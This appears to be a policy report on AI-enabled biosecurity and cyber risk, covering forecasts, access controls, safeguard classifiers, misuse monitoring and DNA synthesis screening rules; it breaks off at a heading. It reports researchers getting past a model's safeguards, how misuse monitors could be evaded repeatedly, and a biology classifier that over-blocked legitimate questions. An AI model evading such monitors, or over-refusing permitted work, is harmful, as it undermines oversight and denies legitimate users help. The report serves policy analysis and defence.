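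The hardest step may also become easier. Bad advice from AI was part of what held novices back in the Active Site trial, and newer models make fewer of those mistakes. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments and direct the equipment that performs them. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work. Even so, such a laboratory could plausibly let someone get laboratory work done without learning to do it.

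An institution can also strengthen a barrier it maintains, as when a bank tightens its payment checks because fraud has increased. Nobody can do the same in response to better AI when the barrier is people's lack of skill. For that reason, Jia and colleagues seem right to warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, even if their estimates of how fast beginners learn turn out to be optimistic.

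### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate how much a gain in laboratory skill would add to the risk of an outbreak. They considered the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Human-caused outbreaks included those from laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

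The median forecast was 0.3% if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. It was 0.7% if 25% of them succeeded, compared with 5% of those using only the internet, and 1.3% if half succeeded. A tenfold rise in laboratory success therefore only roughly quadrupled the forecast.

These figures lie close to a straight line, as they would if about 0.2 percentage points of the risk did not depend on novices' laboratory skill and the remaining 0.1 rose in proportion to it. Accidents, governments and existing experts could account for the fixed part. This is only one way to read a set of medians, and individual forecasters may have reasoned differently. But it explains how the product rule can hold for novices while the total risk rises much more slowly than their success rate.

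After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

An earlier survey by the same institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), also covered controls. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to defeat the safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Experts therefore expected the two kinds of control together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This result depends on the strong assumptions that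 the most capable models are not open-weight and that the major economies all require screening.

Both surveys collected opinions that can't be checked, because the events they concern are too rare, and the respondents' record on related questions is mixed. In the earlier survey, most respondents thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In the later survey, respondents expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did.

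### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the simple model, a person gets one try at each step, but people learn from failure and try again. If someone gets three independent tries at each of the five 50% steps, the chance of passing each step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all five rises from 3% to about 51%. A supplier who refuses a suspicious order but tells no one may delay the buyer by only an afternoon. If the supplier reports the order, other suppliers can refuse too, and the police may visit the buyer before the next try.

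A control can reduce risk by deterring people from trying. If it persuades five of ten would-be offenders to give up, the chance of at least one success falls from 27% to about 15%, even if it does nothing to stop the other five. Offenders also choose their route in response to the defences they see, so a model that treats this choice as random will make a control with an obvious gap look better than it is.

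Most of the probabilities are also unknown. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be 32 times too high or too low. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI assistance runs from 0.15% to 13%. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a risk threshold for biology but concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suspects that multiplying guesses about attackers, attempts and damage is less informative than asking experts what they expect.

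That objection is persuasive when the goal is a single figure for total risk, but comparing controls requires less information. If a control halves the chance of passing a required step and changes nothing else, it halves the total whatever the other probabilities are. Someone choosing between two controls on the same chain can therefore ignore any probability that neither control changes. Writing out the steps also shows where experts disagree. Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters estimate each part of the model, and their median for the AI scenario was 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's 1.0%. Agreement doesn't make the estimate right, since they may all have relied on the same sparse evidence.

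### The cost to legitimate users

A control that stops every offender may still be a bad idea if it also stops everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to prevent harmful uses also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They measure it by multiplying two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

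Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of legitimate uses flagged) × (average effect on a flagged misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged legitimate use)

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more the control reduces misuse than legitimate use. If their product is more than 1, the harm the control prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys, before counting the cost of running it.

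Suppose an AI service has 10 misuses for every 100,000 legitimate uses, and an average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.1. Shutting the service down would affect all users equally, giving a Targetedness Ratio of 1 and a product of 0.1, so it would do far more harm than good. A filter that blocked 80% of misuses and 20% of legitimate uses would score 0.4, which is still worse than doing nothing. An identity check that stopped the same 80% of misuses, but flagged only 2% of legitimate uses and reduced the value of each by a tenth through delay, would score 40. Flagging fewer legitimate uses raises the score tenfold, and delaying them instead of blocking them raises it tenfold again.

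If each misuse did 100,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use did good, the Value Ratio would be 10, and even shutting the service down would be justified. This is the reasoning behind Anderljung and Hazell's exception for catastrophic weapons. But the calculation is unreliable in those cases, because it depends on an average dominated by rare disasters whose frequency nobody knows.

A control can help or harm people who never encounter it directly. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. Spam filters occasionally block a real message, but without them far fewer people would find email worth using. However, a company that restricts access to its best models to prevent misuse may also shut out academics who would have found flaws in them.

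## Who may use the most capable AI systems?

Opening an ordinary account with an AI company often takes little more than an email address, but the company can check who customers are, where they work and what they want to do before it lets them use its most capable models. It can also filter answers, limit how much each customer uses a model, and close accounts.

### What a company can check

An identity check ties an account to a person, often by comparing the photo on a passport or driving licence with a new one. This stops someone the company has banned from returning just by registering another email address, and it gives the police a name if the company reports the person. An affiliation check establishes whether the person belongs to the hospital or security firm they mention, and a purpose check establishes whether the work they describe suits that organisation. These checks don't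 reveal intent, so a scientist who passes all three could still be planning an attack.

Identity checks also let a company restrict some users without restricting all of them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their release. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify its users' identities, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone. The technology news site DIGIT reports that Anthropic said the restrictions were imposed because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic pointed out that other models could find the same flaws. A group of American organisations regained access after the government approved it on June 26.

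### Filters and bans

A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can add classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how blunt these filters can be. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5 instead, a model less capable in biology. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

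In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. In its tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining interventions were false alarms, or whether dangerous requests got through more often.

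Better training can remove only some of these false alarms, because the same request can have a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Someone who read only the scientists' questions might reasonably have worried about their purpose.

Imperfect detection can still be useful if the company bans people it catches. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives the example of a person who needs answers to 100 questions to make a biological weapon, and a monitoring system with a 5% chance of detecting each question. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 100 questions go undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company would have about a 99.4% chance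 of catching the person before they finished.

The system in this example also flags one innocent question in a thousand. A biologist who asked 1,000 questions would have about a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, which is why Redwood Research wants specialists to read flagged conversations before the company bans anyone.

The company is less likely to catch someone who needs only a few good answers. If the person asked ten questions, it would catch them about 40% of the time. The chances of catching each question may not be independent either, since a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. Redwood Research proposes using several different monitoring models to make repeated evasion harder, and banning people who try to evade them. It would require a passport, to stop people from opening several accounts. It would also charge perhaps five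 times the normal price for a model with advanced knowledge of biology, so that customers used it only when they needed to and their fees paid for the human reviewers.

Redwood Research was less worried about a company failing to catch an occasional request for help with hacking. It reasoned that many people already hack for a living, so the main danger was that AI would make their labour much cheaper, and a company could limit that by keeping the total number of harmful requests low. This argument assumed that models were not vastly better than human hackers. It is weaker now that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, because a single user might do serious damage.

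### Trusted access for security work

Trusted access means giving verified users AI capabilities that a company withholds from the public. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI began its security programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April, then announced plans in August to admit more defenders, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

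OpenAI and Anthropic now distinguish defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, from authorised attacks. Security firms carry out these attacks, called penetration tests, to find a client's weaknesses before a criminal does. The testers may need to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The table summarises both companies' terms in late 2026, based on OpenAI's overview of its Daybreak programme and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

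| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a suitable purpose; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals for authorised attacks, and specialised security models |
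| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of their security work and, for organisations, secure accounts | Defensive work, including confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Evidence of genuine testing work, and background checks on staff | Penetration tests and exploits, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only | Permission to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people |

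Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently. For example, a company with its own testing team can provide a recognised security certificate, the team leader's name and proof of the team's skill. A testing firm can point to formal accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

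Approval does not remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage at all tiers. OpenAI's customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access. They also have to switch on the reduced safeguards, so the normal ones stay in place for their other work.

Anthropic normally requires customers in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The October version of its terms adds that people must be able to review what the automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention. OpenAI treats retention separately from access, so a customer who gains access to Daybreak does not automatically gain the right to have nothing stored.

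### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI offers biologists more than one route to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for its general models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation, and describe research that fits its mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines, analysing genetic data and teaching under supervision. The organisation must make someone responsible for monitoring misuse by its staff, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

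GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences, has stricter conditions for access. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI was launching it only to selected enterprise customers. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, strong internal oversight and tight security, and requires a government ID from the person who submits the form.

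OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows approved biologists to get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful applications, but still blocks help with weapons. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

Google has restricted access to some individual models. In November 2024 its research arm, Google DeepMind, released the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, but reserved the parameters for academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. The ban on commercial use suggests that Google was protecting its business as well as the public. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations for research.

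### Is it fair to give some people more?

The main argument for tiered access is that a single rule for everyone is either too strict for a vaccine researcher or too loose for a stranger. A company that knows who is asking can answer the researcher and refuse the stranger. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* goes further and argues that advanced AI should give defenders a real advantage. A hospital's security team, for example, could find and fix a flaw before criminals discover it with a weaker model.

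Tiered access also eases the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because a two-day wait for approval hinders a legitimate user much less than daily refusals do. This argument doesn't apply to people who never get approval.

Verification favours applicants that are easy to check. A security certificate or an annual report shows that a company is well established, but not that its staff are more honest than a newcomer's. OpenAI's Red tier and Anthropic's two higher tiers exclude individuals. Foreign institutions face further obstacles, because Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. This precaution is sensible, but it can exclude an honest hospital because of its government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

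The companies can reply that their lower tiers cover most defensive work, and that anyone can use their public models to review code and fix known flaws. This is a good answer for a small business protecting its own systems, but it helps less if a customer does penetration testing or the check goes wrong. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support agent told a user who had failed OpenAI's verification that the programme allowed no retries or appeals, and that the company could not explain the result. Anthropic lets people apply again after seven days. Letting applicants appeal to a person would admit some honest ones without loosening the standard.

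Privacy is a more difficult problem because the company needs personal information to check users. Techzine reports that Anthropic may store a scan of a user's ID, a photo or video, and measurements of their face, depending on the method. Logs of a security team's conversations with a model may also describe unfixed weaknesses in its employer's network, which anyone who stole the logs could attack. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control. That would reduce the risk for large customers, but individuals would still have to trust the company with their documents.

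Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves, who can exploit both the model's abilities and the account holder's good reputation, so both companies have tightened security. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical key that connects to their device, so a stolen password is not enough. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require Defense Access customers to use login methods that resist phishing, and will stop accepting API keys, the long codes that programs use in place of a password.

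These measures do little about a dishonest employee, who already has a legitimate login. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can get past verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. The requirement to watch for misuse by staff addresses this, but relies on the customer to carry it out. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards. There seems to be no public evidence on how often verified users abuse their access, so it is hard to judge how well the checks work.

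Tiers also give AI companies power over other people's work. The legal terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Cyber* let the company suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. Companies need to act quickly when they suspect an attack, but a defender that has built its work around one model could lose access at a bad moment, and a company could in principle favour its friends. Customers can switch to a competitor only if the competitor approves them. Published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal after an emergency suspension would protect customers better without delaying the suspension.

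Government involvement can restrain a company, but it can also give one government influence over who gets access in other countries. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so American officials have a say in which foreign power companies can use Anthropic's least restricted tools.

### Models without an account

Redwood Research concedes that its proposals do nothing about open-weight models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to close, and the developer can't see their questions or take back the parameters. Restrictions on a company's best model therefore delay harm, at most, until an open-weight model can do the same things.

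This problem is more acute for specialised biological models. They learn from data such as protein structures or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to design medicines and predict the effects of mutations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, though this group may have included as few as 13 tools. The survey found no sign that developers kept the more dangerous tools less accessible.

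Developers ran biosecurity tests before fewer than 2.5% of AI model releases, according to a 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, cited in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black. More than 100 researchers had endorsed a commitment to such tests. The figure doesn't show what share of models have safeguards. Many of the untested models may also be harmless, such as a tool that counts cells in a photograph.

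Some developers add safeguards, most often by leaving data about dangerous viruses out of training. Researchers have shown that users can partly undo this safeguard, and Righetti and colleagues found that AI coding assistants reduce the skill needed to do so. They consider the model they studied a low risk at present, since other public models already perform better on some of the tasks that matter, but they worry that the same weakness would persist in more capable models. They recommend that developers of powerful biological models verify users instead of relying on data filtering.

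Restricting who may use a model would mean keeping its parameters private, which would make some academic research harder. Academics download open models to inspect them, adapt them and repeat one another's work, and a small university may not be able to pay for access to a private model. Restricting only the few models with serious potential for misuse would spare most researchers, but someone would first have to test the models to find out which ones those are.

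Even then, another group could build an open version. Righetti and colleagues note that three MIT graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. They also estimate that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. By contrast, the public collection of protein structures it was trained on took decades and about $12 billion to assemble.

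If good data is that much scarcer than computing power, it may be the better thing to control. Righetti and colleagues discuss a proposal to require researchers to prove their identity and get approval before using certain new datasets about dangerous viruses. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls of this kind. Such controls can't recall data that is already public, and Righetti and colleagues are unsure how much a harmful model would need new data.

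### Customers who rent computing power

Training a model or running a large open-weight one takes powerful chips, which many people rent from cloud companies. These companies could therefore check who their customers are even when no AI company is involved. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

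The identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order, and the reports on a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Export controls impose a narrower duty. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer based in a country such as China would use advanced chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because this duty depends on what a company knows, it gives the company little reason to ask more questions.

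Even a final rule like the proposed one would not cover American customers. The reports would probably also miss most biological models, because these models take so little computing power to train. Identity checks would at least leave a record of foreign customers who rented chips, but a small enough model can run on a computer its user already owns.

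## How are synthetic DNA and laboratory services controlled?

To use a virus or toxin design made on a computer, a person needs the matching DNA or RNA, the molecules that carry genetic instructions. Laboratories commonly order these molecules from specialist companies. The customer sends a sequence of letters, one for each nucleotide (a building block of DNA or RNA), and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Scientists use this service to develop vaccines and medicines and to study ordinary genes.

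*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for biological misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. The paper cites Sentinel Bio, a charitable biosecurity funder that compared synthesis with more than 200 other physical chokepoints. Sentinel already supported screening when it made the comparison, so it was not neutral.

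A chokepoint should also have few suppliers, and synthesis fits that part of the definition less well. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 known providers worldwide and finds that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of companies that screen, since Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened and the smaller ones were inconsistent.

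### How a supplier handles an order

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the procedure that large suppliers developed through their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). It starts with sequence screening, in which software compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with a general library such as GenBank, the US government's collection of public DNA sequences. The general library helps prevent false alarms, because a sequence that also occurs in harmless organisms is less likely to be a concern.

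An order for synthetic DNA may pose no danger even if it matches a dangerous organism. Many of a pathogen's genes serve routine functions, such as replication, and a scientist may want one of them for a harmless experiment. For years American guidance nevertheless counted any sequence unique to a regulated organism as a "sequence of concern". In September 2024, after scientists and companies objected, the White House narrowed the term to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

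When the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it and accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for more information about the customer. The decision also depends on customer screening, in which suppliers ask every customer for details such as an institution and an address, and check names against government lists. Customers who order a sequence of concern must also explain what it is for and show that they work somewhere with a legitimate use for it. A stated purpose that doesn't suit the customer's job is one warning sign.

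If the supplier still has concerns after questioning the customer, US guidance is to contact the FBI, which has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. Suppliers find this awkward because customers trust them with confidential designs. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years. The US government recommended that period in 2010 because prosecutors have eight years to bring a case for possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

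Human review is expensive. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a list of concerning sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the idea within months after criticism. The pressure to cut screening costs has grown since then, because the price of DNA has fallen while experts' salaries have not, so screening takes a larger share of the revenue from each order.

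Free software has reduced part of the cost of screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, provides an open-source screening tool. SecureDNA, which began as a project at MIT, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This protects customers' trade secrets and prevents anyone from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. Neither tool follows up matches, so a small supplier still needs someone with the time and knowledge to do so, for example by telephoning the customer's employer.

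### From voluntary practice to the 2024 framework

Suppliers started screening orders before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, an American company, began testing screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that a published sequence could replace a live sample. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as safe as possible, to show how little some suppliers checked.

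That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to influence future regulation. They disliked a recent law, passed by Congress in 2004, that made unauthorised work on smallpox punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the smallpox vaccine too. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five companies founded the IGSC in November 2009.

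The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance for synthetic DNA suppliers in 2010 and left compliance voluntary. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most suppliers were following it. The institute also pointed out that federally funded scientists bought a very large share of the DNA, so the government could press the remaining suppliers to comply by telling those scientists which suppliers to use. The White House adopted this approach in 2024.

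| Document | Who must comply | Shortest sequence to screen for | How long to keep records | Who checks the screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 HHS guidance | Nobody | 200 nucleotides | 8 years | Nobody |
| 2023 HHS guidance | Nobody | 50 nucleotides | 3 years, or 8 if possible | Nobody |
| 2024 White House framework | Federally funded buyers | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | At least 3 years | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
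| 2026 national policy | Federally funded buyers | 50 nucleotides | At least 8 years | A federal agency |

The 2023 guidance also extended screening from double-stranded DNA to other forms of DNA and RNA, and asked suppliers to consider harmful sequences from unregulated organisms.

Federally funded researchers were due to start following the 2024 framework on April 26, 2025, but President Trump had already revoked the executive order behind it. On May 5, he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues found researchers who disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied.

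### The 2026 national policy

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out its main terms. NTI has campaigned for DNA screening for years. The policy binds organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee. They may buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) only from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory.

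To be certified, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener verified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, explains that a DNA maker, an equipment manufacturer and a reseller can meet these requirements jointly. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of certified suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

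The biggest change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier will check whether screening works. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run red-team tests, in which testers pose as dishonest customers. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies in a private test had been willing to fill orders designed to get past screening. The IGSC said its members had screened correctly and called the study misleading, because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT. An official test that concealed the buyer's identity could settle such disputes.

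NSTM-6 will also have screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a warning will no longer depend on a supplier's willingness to report its own customer. Suppliers must still report any concern they can't resolve. Companies could also warn one another, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues that those that do should have legal protection.

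A university that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. University administrators therefore have strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT as expecting a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety staff.

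The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027. That timetable depends on NIST, whose duties are subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The government's record also gives reason for caution, because NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced the technical standards and tests that the 2023 executive order asked for when President Trump revoked it 15 months later.

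### Private buyers

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens receives none. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that NSTM-6 will bind most buyers. It could still miss most of the danger, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding.

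How much the policy hinders such a person depends on whether suppliers also screen their private customers. A company that has already paid for verified screening may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that most will. NTI points out that nothing requires companies to do so, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. If a supplier that doesn't screen is easy to find, offenders can order from it, and the other suppliers' checks achieve much less.

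Some laws do apply to private orders. American law requires government authorisation to possess certain pathogens and toxins, and in some cases the DNA that encodes them. Export rules restrict sales abroad. Epstein and colleagues note that a supplier who sends a regulated sequence to an unauthorised customer may be liable, even though no law requires the supplier to check orders for such sequences. These laws give careful companies a reason to screen, but they have less influence on a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

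Some scientists think screening adds little, because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This argument is strongest for federally funded laboratories, the ones NSTM-6 covers, and much weaker for a private buyer whom no funder supervises.

Congress could extend the rules to every sale. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require all companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and check customers who want sequences of concern. The Department of Commerce would list those sequences, with special attention to any that could create a pandemic pathogen. Because the bill regulates sellers, a buyer could not avoid it by using private money. A later president also could not withdraw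 it the way President Trump withdrew the 2024 framework.

H.R. 10197 is a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. NTI's preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer, including sales to foreign customers. The Department of Commerce would have one year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against sequences designed by AI. Neither bill had become law by November 12, 2026, and NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

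GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 3 open letter calling for mandatory screening. Its signatories included life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, said she signed partly because AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory skills. Those results come from written tests, but the case for screening doesn't depend on them, since even a skilled person needs the DNA.

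Several large suppliers support legislation too. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, endorsed S. 3741. They may be worried about attacks, but they also have a commercial reason, because a company that screens has to compete with cheaper ones that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. They would encourage independent screening firms and public NIST standards, so that a small supplier could buy screening instead of building its own system.

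### Rules in other countries

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require everyone who sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to carry out screening, whoever the buyer is. Companies would have to check customers who order sequences of concern or benchtop synthesizers. National authorities would audit suppliers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. As written, the proposal is stricter than NSTM-6, but it was still under consideration when Mehta and Hopkins described it, and they expected it to be adopted in 2027.

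The United Kingdom issued guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and request updated details every 18 months. Customers are supposed to say when an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. Compliance is voluntary, and the UK has nothing comparable to the American threat to withdraw funding. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

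According to Mehta and Hopkins, China and India have no national policy on screening, although two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the IGSC. Zakaria and colleagues think many countries lack rules because their governments have not yet considered the subject, rather than because anyone opposes screening. If they are right, rules would be easier to introduce.

American rules can affect foreign suppliers because the United States buys about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and companies that want those customers have to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, but NSTM-6 covers only part of that market. An offender could also order from a supplier that sells nothing to Americans, so the share of orders that suppliers screen overstates the share of offenders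 they would stop.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected a large benefit from compulsory screening, on the assumption that all the major economies would have it. So far, none of the governments described here requires screening for every buyer.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop the order 72% of the time. If refusals had no further consequences, a buyer who tried three suppliers would have about a 63% chance of getting the order from at least one. Reporting the first refusal could therefore be worth more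 than a small improvement in screening software.

Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that an offender can't work out which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. This conflicts somewhat with the public list of certified suppliers. Universities need the list to know which suppliers they can buy from, but it also shows which companies are not certified. Some of those companies will screen orders anyway, so the list is an imperfect guide for an offender.

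### Benchtop synthesizers

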